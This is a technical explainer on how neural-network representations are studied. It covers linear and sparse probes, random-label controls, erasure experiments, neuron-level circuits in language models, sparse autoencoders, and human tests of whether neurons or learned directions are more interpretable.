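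Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to determine the features from the activations. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, that these directions are distinct enough for the sum to be decodable, and that features occur in every combination of $K$. They then prove that no other list can describe all the activations with fewer directions per input, and that any shorter list needs at least $2K$ directions for some inputs. For example, if a single feature "sidewalk-tree" replaced "tree" and "sidewalk", describing a tree on its own would require a second feature that cancels the sidewalk.

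The theory implies that sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of directions from activations, should keep finding the same common features as the lists grow. In two large text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger list, up to 131,072. Lists trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The features were much more stable than one would expect if they were arbitrary, though many still depended on the list or the data.

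The proof also makes strong assumptions about features. Many real properties exclude one another, like the colours in Thorpe's example, so features do not occur in every combination. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features are sparse.

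## What a probe can show about where a concept is encoded

Superposition theory describes the codes that a network could use. To find out which code a trained network does use, researchers often begin with a probe, a small model that they train to predict a known property of the input from the network's activations. The network itself stays unchanged. For a property with several possible values, such as a word's part of speech, a linear probe has the form

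$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $A$ has one row of weights for each value, and $b$ has one number for each value. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, the probe reduces to the linear readout described earlier, which fires when $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold.

If a linear probe works on new inputs, a flat boundary in activation space separates inputs with the property from inputs without it, at that layer and for inputs like those tested. The network may still have no feature for the property. In the pair code, which has one unit per coloured shape, Olah's "red" probe adds up four units. A probe that adds up the units for a red circle, a green star, a blue square and a black triangle picks out those four objects just as well, although no two of them share a colour or shape.

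### The dimension-counting problem

The pair code allows every selection because it has as many dimensions as objects. In general, a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can fit any labelling of $d + 1$ examples in general position, which here means that no single hyperplane contains them all. To see why, give each example a target $y_i$ of 1 or −1 and require

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d+1.$$

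These are $d + 1$ linear equations in $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $b$. In general position, they have exactly one solution for any targets.

Adding examples reduces the problem only gradually. With $2(d + 1)$ examples in general position, a linear classifier can still fit exactly half of all labellings. BERT, an early transformer that many probing studies use, has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of 769 such examples and has a 50% chance of fitting a random labelling of 1,538.

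The number of distinct concepts matters more than the number of examples, so a large dataset does not necessarily help. Suppose a researcher probes for "animal" using 500 nouns in 20 sentences each. If each noun's vectors lie close together, the 10,000 examples form only 500 clusters, and the probe can learn an arbitrary label for each one. It will then do well on new sentences that contain the same nouns.

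### Held-out concepts and random labels

One remedy is to test the probe on concepts it wasn't trained on. A colour probe trained without stars still works on stars in the attribute code, which has separate units for colours and shapes. It fails in the pair code because the units for stars are never active during training, so the probe learns nothing about them. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) split their data on places this way, fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

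Another remedy is to measure how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which the word kept in all sentences. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, an early network that computes word embeddings in context:

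| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any tags. A probe of that size, trained to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, did better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

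In the coloured-shapes example, red applies to four of the sixteen objects, and a random control label could apply to any of the 1,820 possible sets of four. A linear probe can separate every one of these sets from the remaining objects in the pair code, but only 332 of them (18%) in the attribute code. A probe for red is perfect in both codes, but it does better than a typical probe for random labels only in the attribute code. High selectivity therefore suggests that the code places items with the property together, which the pair code does not do.

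*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same random tag every time, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for the effort it takes to learn the labels as well as for its errors.

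Recent studies design the control around the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will solve a task when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks the link to individual states. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one.

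When Sakata and colleagues shuffled only the test labels, accuracy fell from at least 0.74 to below 0.02. This confirms that their method matches individual items to the right labels. Unlike a control task, however, the shuffle does not measure what a probe could have memorised.

### Probes that count neurons

An ordinary linear probe can spread its weights over every coordinate, so researchers test whether a concept has its own neuron by ranking the coordinates or limiting how many the probe may use.

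Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked about 2,000 neurons in each of several translation and language models, which were recurrent networks of a type that preceded transformers. They trained a linear probe with the penalty

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

and ranked neurons by the size of their weights. The first term pushes most weights towards zero, while the second encourages correlated neurons to share weight. Months of the year depended on just a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs involved several dozen. The ten words that most activated the "month" neuron included "presidential".

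For English part-of-speech tags in a translation model, the full probe was 93.5% accurate. Its accuracy was 69.8% when all but the top-ranked 10% of neurons were set to zero, and 15.8% when only the bottom 10% were kept. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained the probe on each group alone, accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top group and 80.6% for the bottom group, so most of the information was also available from the lowest-ranked neurons. Giving each word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, which is better than both retrained probes, so the selected neurons may mainly help to identify words.

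Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that weights are an unreliable guide to importance, partly because correlated neurons can stand in for each other. They instead added dimensions one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved predictions on held-out data. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would normally mean training about 38,400 probes. Their solution was to model the activations for each value $v$ of an attribute, such as past or present tense, as a Gaussian distribution:

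$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v).$$

To get the probe for any subset of dimensions, one deletes the other dimensions' entries from the mean $\mu_v$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, without retraining.

Across 36 languages, grammatical attributes such as number and tense needed about 35 of BERT's dimensions on average, and adding more helped little. They needed only about 10 dimensions of fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. These counts depend on how well the Gaussian model fits, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show that it fits some dimensions badly. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which continues this approach, compares probes by how much information they extract, but acknowledges that this differs from the real aim of identifying which parts of a model encode a property.

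Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used $k$-sparse probes, which have at most $k$ nonzero weights. They probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. For each one, they kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature, then retrained the probe on fewer and fewer neurons, from 256 down to one.

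Some properties of whole passages, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, seemed to have their own neurons, but compound words did not. Many single neurons distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing either word, but in ordinary text those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

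However, a feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons because the model has one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe for "athlete" might need several because each sport has its own neuron. In the athlete example, one can check whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete, but Gurnee and colleagues note that this check does not work for the soccer player example.

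A one-neuron probe can also succeed when the neuron isn't specific to the concept. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet such titles accounted for less than half of its activations, because it also responded to section titles, which were rare in the probe's data.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons can detect a phrase accurately even when other text activates them most strongly. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few features from a large learned dictionary. On a standard set of sparse-probing tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in all the models tested. Neurons also reached a mean AUC of 0.988 on 1,500 two-word phrases. But the text that most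 strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the target phrase, compared with 75.6% of the time for transcoder features.

This is partly because the phrases are rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that a random negative example outscores a random occurrence of the phrase 1.2% of the time. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the negative examples resemble ordinary text, about 1,200 other tokens will outscore it. Larger layers may have more room for such phrases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the top text matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

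### Why the counts depend on the axes

Rotating the activations does not affect an unrestricted linear probe, because its weights can rotate with them, which keeps all dot products the same. But the number of nonzero weights can change from one to $d$. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, weights of (1, 0) become (0.71, 0.71), so a one-neuron feature becomes a two-neuron feature. The sum of the squared weights is still 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises to 1.41, so the first term in the penalty used by Dalvi and colleagues favours probes that line up with the axes.

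Counts of neurons are therefore most meaningful in a privileged basis, which is why Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP activations. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used fastText vectors and BERT's final layer, which is part of the residual stream. The coordinates of these embeddings do not pass through a nonlinearity. Their counts are specific to these coordinates and could change if the embeddings were rotated.

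Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, counted how many sparse autoencoder features a probe needs for each concept. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. A $k$-sparse probe generally needed about 10 features per concept before its accuracy levelled off. Most features were related to only one of the four concepts, though they may also be related to concepts the study did not label.

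A probe can do well with few neurons even when the concept is not aligned with individual neurons. Suppose a yes-or-no property has a random direction in 768 dimensions, the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the two classes are six standard deviations apart. A full linear probe is then 99.9% accurate. The 35 neurons with the largest weights account for about a quarter of the direction's squared length, which preserves half of the separation, so a probe limited to them is still about 94% accurate. The best single neuron reaches only about 64%, so good performance with one neuron is much stronger evidence of alignment than good performance with 35.

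### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe can also find information that plays no part in the network's later computation. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Erasing a single direction $w$ of length 1 replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

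Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, erases the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value. The control erases the same number of random directions.

A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much erasure hurt prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since erasing them from the final layer can only show whether they are used after that point.

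Erasing part-of-speech information made word prediction less accurate, but how much depends on the erasure method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more targeted methods. Mean projection erases the differences between class averages, and LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. The table shows the results for 12 broad parts of speech. Accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

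| Erasure method | Directions erased | Accuracy after erasing parts of speech | Accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| INLP (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

BERT seems to use the information, but most of the 32-point drop in the original experiment probably came from erasing too much other information. For two finer sets of grammatical labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP did less damage than erasing random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses that information, although the newer methods did.

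Superposition also makes erasure harder to interpret. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.6, erasing the "cat" direction also shortens the "happy" direction to 0.8 of its length. A drop in performance could then come from weakening "happy". Erasing random directions is a weak control for this because they rarely overlap so much with any particular feature. Elazar and colleagues therefore also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. For broad parts of speech, this fully restored performance, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the loss.

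Another approach is to compare models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models handle grammar better when a probe can recover more of it from their activations. The study covers 32 models and uses three kinds of syntax probe. One kind learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The models' handling of grammar is measured with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

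None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP scores, and the best-fitting one explained about 5% of the variation between models. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "himself" with their antecedents showed a significant correlation. A control probe trained on word meanings could also correlate strongly with a task of this kind. In harder tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the grammatical link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases.

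These results make probe accuracy a poor measure of a model's grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence about whether a given model uses the directions the probe found, because the models could all use similar directions with different success. Interventions test more directly whether a model uses those directions. Gurnee and colleagues set a "French" neuron to zero, which raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8% on average, but the largest model's by only 0.2%. Mueller and colleagues found that changing the top autoencoder feature for one concept often affected other concepts, even when the feature had seemed specific to one. Sakata and colleagues report a similar gap between decoding and control for parent–child relations.

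### Which questions each probe can answer

| Method | Does a concept have its own neuron? | Does it have its own direction? | Does a relation have its own direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe tested on familiar concepts | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, since the probe may have memorised labels | Cannot tell |
| Linear probe tested on held-out concepts, with a random-label control | Cannot tell | Can find a direction that generalises, but not show that other concepts do not use it | Only if the probe is fitted to pairs of items |
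| One-neuron probe on MLP activations | Can find a candidate, which then needs checking on a wide range of text | A failure leaves this open | Cannot tell |
| Probe limited to several neurons | Can show that no single neuron is enough, if the one-neuron version fails | Cannot tell superposition from composition | Cannot tell |
| Erasure | Can show whether later layers depend on a neuron | Can show whether later layers depend on a direction | Only if the erased direction came from pairs of items |

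It is hard to establish that a direction encodes only one concept, because this means ruling out every other concept. A probe for the red circle in the attribute code does not show that other objects share the red circle's axes. Only probes for other objects, such as red squares or blue circles, would show that.

Probes on single items are not enough to show how a space encodes relations. Probes for red and green, trained on all sixteen objects, are perfectly accurate in both codes, but only the attribute code has the same step from red to green for every shape. One can detect this difference by averaging the steps for circles, squares and triangles and checking whether the average predicts the step for stars.

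## Single neurons compared with learned directions in trained models

Psychologists had a similar argument about brains before researchers looked for concept neurons in language models. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Jeffrey Bowers restates a position he defended in 2009. He takes very selective brain cells, such as one in the human hippocampus that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, as support for localist models of how people recognise familiar people, objects and words. Like Page, he allows a neuron to respond less strongly to similar things. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a stricter condition from his 2009 article, that the neuron "does not directly contribute to the representation of anything else".

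Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that a selective response does not show that a neuron represents only one object. In one study, a single temporal-lobe neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. It may have responded to a feature of that face that many untested faces share. They also cite an estimate that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 different objects. Bowers had suggested that these could all be views of the same person. But the estimate implies that a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of all distinct stimuli, so if it responded to only one, there could be at most 500 distinct stimuli.

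Activity alone cannot show whether a network's encoding is localist or distributed, because both theories predict that several units respond to each item and that each unit responds at least weakly to several items. For example, in the interactive activation model of reading, the input "blur" also partly activates the word unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland therefore distinguish what a unit responds to from the network's knowledge, which is stored in its connections. If the unit for "time" is removed from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, but it still recognizes the other words.

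Silencing a unit can test whether it alone stands for a concept. If it does, silencing it should remove that concept and leave everything else intact. In a distributed code, silencing a unit should slightly impair several concepts, as it did in the network that Hinton and colleagues damaged. If a localist code has spare copies of each unit, one has to silence all the copies together. Like one-neuron probes, the test also needs a wide range of other inputs. Such tests are very hard to do in a brain, but in an artificial network one can set any activation to any value.

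One also has to decide what counts as a single concept. Plaut and McClelland point out that people eat each piece of toast only once, so they must recognise it from their experience of other pieces. A single unit for toast would miss distinctions that sometimes matter, while a separate unit for every past piece would make recognition depend on many units at once. Bowers replies that the theory only requires a unit for each category a person can identify, so McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it apart from the others.

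### Why the axes matter in an MLP

In a language model, the test makes most sense for MLP neurons, because they form a privileged basis and the coordinates of the residual stream do not. The equations of a simple MLP show why. If $r$ is the stream vector at one token, the MLP computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\, h,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $h$ holds the neurons' activations and $m$ is the output.

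If we rotate the residual stream, replacing $r$ with $Rr$, we can compensate by replacing $W_{\text{up}}$ with $W_{\text{up}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ with $RW_{\text{down}}$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, every neuron still receives the same input, and the output is the original output rotated by $R$.

Rotating the neurons' inputs before the ReLU changes what the layer computes, and changing the matrices around it generally cannot correct this. For example, the ReLU turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. A 45-degree rotation turns the same inputs into about $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The ReLU therefore makes the neuron axes special, but the MLP's output $m$ has no such axes, since each neuron writes to the stream along a direction that usually involves all of the stream's coordinates.

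A privileged basis does not force a network to align concepts with neurons, however, and superposition can still mix several meanings in each one.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main alternative to studying neurons is to learn a new set of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

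$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k f_k d_k.$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $g$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_k$, and all the columns together form the dictionary. A common training objective is

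$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k,$$

with the $d_k$ kept at length 1. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

If this works perfectly, the SAE converts a code distributed over neurons into one that is localist over features. Each concept then has its own unit in the SAE, although its direction $d_k$ may involve every neuron in the original layer.

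The sparsity term can also distort the features. Suppose the network represents "animal" and "dog" along two orthogonal directions of length 1, and every dog activates both. Using a separate feature for each adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity term. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so it adds only 1.41. The SAE may therefore learn a combined dog feature, while its "animal" feature responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. This is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one and leaves unexpected gaps in it. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, such as "animal" into "bird", "fish" and "dog", so the number of features one finds depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

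### A small circuit of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give absorption and splitting as two reasons to return to neurons. Another is that an SAE never reconstructs its input exactly, so any explanation in terms of its features leaves something unexplained. They tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on few enough neurons that SAEs are unnecessary for tracing circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks.

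Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Each example is a pair of sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For instance, "The parent" should be followed by "is" and "The parents" by "are". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to select the circuit and 40 others to test it. The measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

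To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over a dataset. This is mean ablation, which removes the information that a unit carries about the current sentence. They then reversed the roles, ablating the circuit and leaving its complement $\bar{C}$ intact. If $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated, the two scores are

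$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

with each difference averaged over the test sentences. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 5 points and the fully ablated model by 0. If the circuit alone favours it by 4.5 and the rest of the model by 0.5, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

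Testing every possible circuit is impractical, so they gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on $m$, and kept the units with the highest scores. The first method, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity of $m$ to a unit over several values between its activations for the two sentences. The second, RelP, temporarily treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants, and multiplies the change in the unit's activation by a single gradient:

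$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences. The final tests always used the original model.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP outputs. This fits the argument about privileged axes, since the outputs contain the same information in coordinates with no special role. Earlier comparisons that favoured SAEs had used the MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits of SAE features. In two Gemma 2 models, the advantage over MLP outputs was also a hundredfold or close to it, and neurons remained competitive with SAEs.

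Two hundred neurons is far fewer than we would expect if the code were randomly oriented. If a layer of 14,336 neurons, as in Llama 3.1 8B, stored the subject's number along a random direction and later layers read it along the same direction, the 200 neurons with the largest weights would carry only about 11% of the signal.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another model had written automatically, and sorted them into six groups:

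| Group | Neurons | Examples of the neurons' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | An English-specific neuron, a multilingual one and one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "Statehood" |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None given beyond the group's name |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

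They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, at least one constant changed the model's top answer to fit the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. In most cases, scaling that neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single neuron can control an interpretable step in a computation. But the neuron does not stand for Austin or any other city, since it has the same effect for many states.

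### Why a sparse circuit is not one neuron per concept

In the coloured-shapes example, a circuit can be small without being localist for the items it distinguishes. The attribute code needs only the units for red and green to tell a red circle from a green circle. Those two units form a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, but neither stands for the red circle, because the code also uses both for squares, triangles and stars.

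The neurons in the agreement circuit may also have other roles. Both scores come from agreement sentences, so they do not measure what else the 200 neurons do. A neuron could help with plural subjects, French text and computer code and still belong to a circuit with perfect scores. The descriptions in the Texas circuit suggest such sharing, since one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Two hundred neurons are also a lot for one grammatical attribute, even if they carry out different steps. The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

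Some neurons may not represent any concept. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found neurons that detect particular tokens and short word sequences, but also neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is. A confidence-regulating neuron could matter for many tasks and belong to many circuits.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests specificity more directly by applying a version of the removal test to words with two meanings, such as "match" and "light". For 53 such words in GPT-2, ablating neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating an equal number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either. A localist code with several neurons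 per word sense would produce this pattern, though other words could depend on the same neurons. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating comparable groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

Neurons can specialise strongly at the coarser level of broad abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for one task and replaced their activations with those from an alternative input. Doing this for language tasks reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The pattern held across six models and shows that some broad abilities depend on different neurons, though the concepts within each ability could still be encoded in a thoroughly distributed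 way.

Removing a unit can have little effect even when the network uses the feature that unit detects. In the network studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), some units seemed to detect interpretable properties, such as whether a word is a function word like "the" or a content word like "tree". Ablating the unit for this distinction had almost no effect on predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The network used the feature but spread it over so many units that it didn't depend on any one of them. This network has an unusual design in which the feed-forward layers compute a form of logic, but the same could happen in any network with redundant units.

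The results also depend somewhat on what replaces the silenced activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares replacing them with zeros and with averages. For neuron circuits found with RelP, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.80 in the test with the lowest agreement, so the choice rarely reverses the conclusion.

### What people see in neurons and in dictionaries

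A neuron's causal importance does not guarantee that people can understand it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with human observers and two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Of the 481 people they recruited, 392 passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

In each trial, participants saw two sets of nine images on opposite sides of the screen, one set that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly. They chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set. This is easy when the images in that set share a clear visual pattern and harder when the unit responds to several unrelated things. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. One group of participants saw images for neurons, and another saw images for learned directions. Each participant did 40 trials, each with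 a different unit.

The study used 80 neurons per network and matched a learned direction to each. To find it, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They did not use an SAE. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the table of activations $A$, with one row per image, as

$$A \approx Z D^\top,$$

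where the columns of $D$ are ten directions, $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. They used the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

The first experiment, like earlier studies, had a flaw: participants could succeed by recognizing an image's category rather than the feature a unit responds to. For example, if a unit responds to fish scales, the strongly activating images may all show fish while the weakly activating images show dogs, so participants can choose the fish without noticing the scales. The other two experiments therefore took the weakly activating images from the same category as the strongly activating ones, or a related category, where possible.

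| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did better than single neurons in all three experiments, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap was largest in the second experiment, where participants were correct in 76.2% of trials for neurons and 85.1% for directions. If participants guess whenever they see no pattern, they saw one in about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for directions, a gap about twice as large. The directions also became clearer in deeper layers of both networks, whereas the neurons showed no significant trend. In a separate check, the networks' decisions were at least as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons.

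To measure how far a direction $d$ is from a single neuron in a layer of $p$ neurons, Colin and colleagues used the index

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the length. It is 1 for a direction that lies along one neuron's axis and 0 for one that weights all neurons equally. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an equal mixture of 100 neurons would score 0.40. The clearest visual patterns thus tended to involve many neurons. Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, although a rotated code with no superposition would lower it too.

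These results are compatible with the agreement circuits. Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour depends on, while Colin and colleagues measured whether a unit's strongest inputs look alike. A behaviour could depend on only a few units even if each unit's strongest inputs look different from one another. The two studies also used very different networks. In their human study, Colin and colleagues compared each neuron with a direction fitted to that neuron's own top images, which leaves open whether a dictionary trained on all of a layer's activations would do equally well.

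### Controls on learned dictionaries

An SAE can have too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often use language models to inspect them. One model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it. Another uses the description to predict which words in other passages activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

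Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this method by training SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random weights scored noticeably lower in the smallest. The method failed, as it should, only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

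This control hints at why SAE features from random networks can score well. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors, as long as the word's initial vector stays the same. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "responds to the word 'serendipitous'" fits the feature very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Trained networks therefore contain something that random ones lack, but the usual scores don't measure it. A high score alone is poor evidence that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

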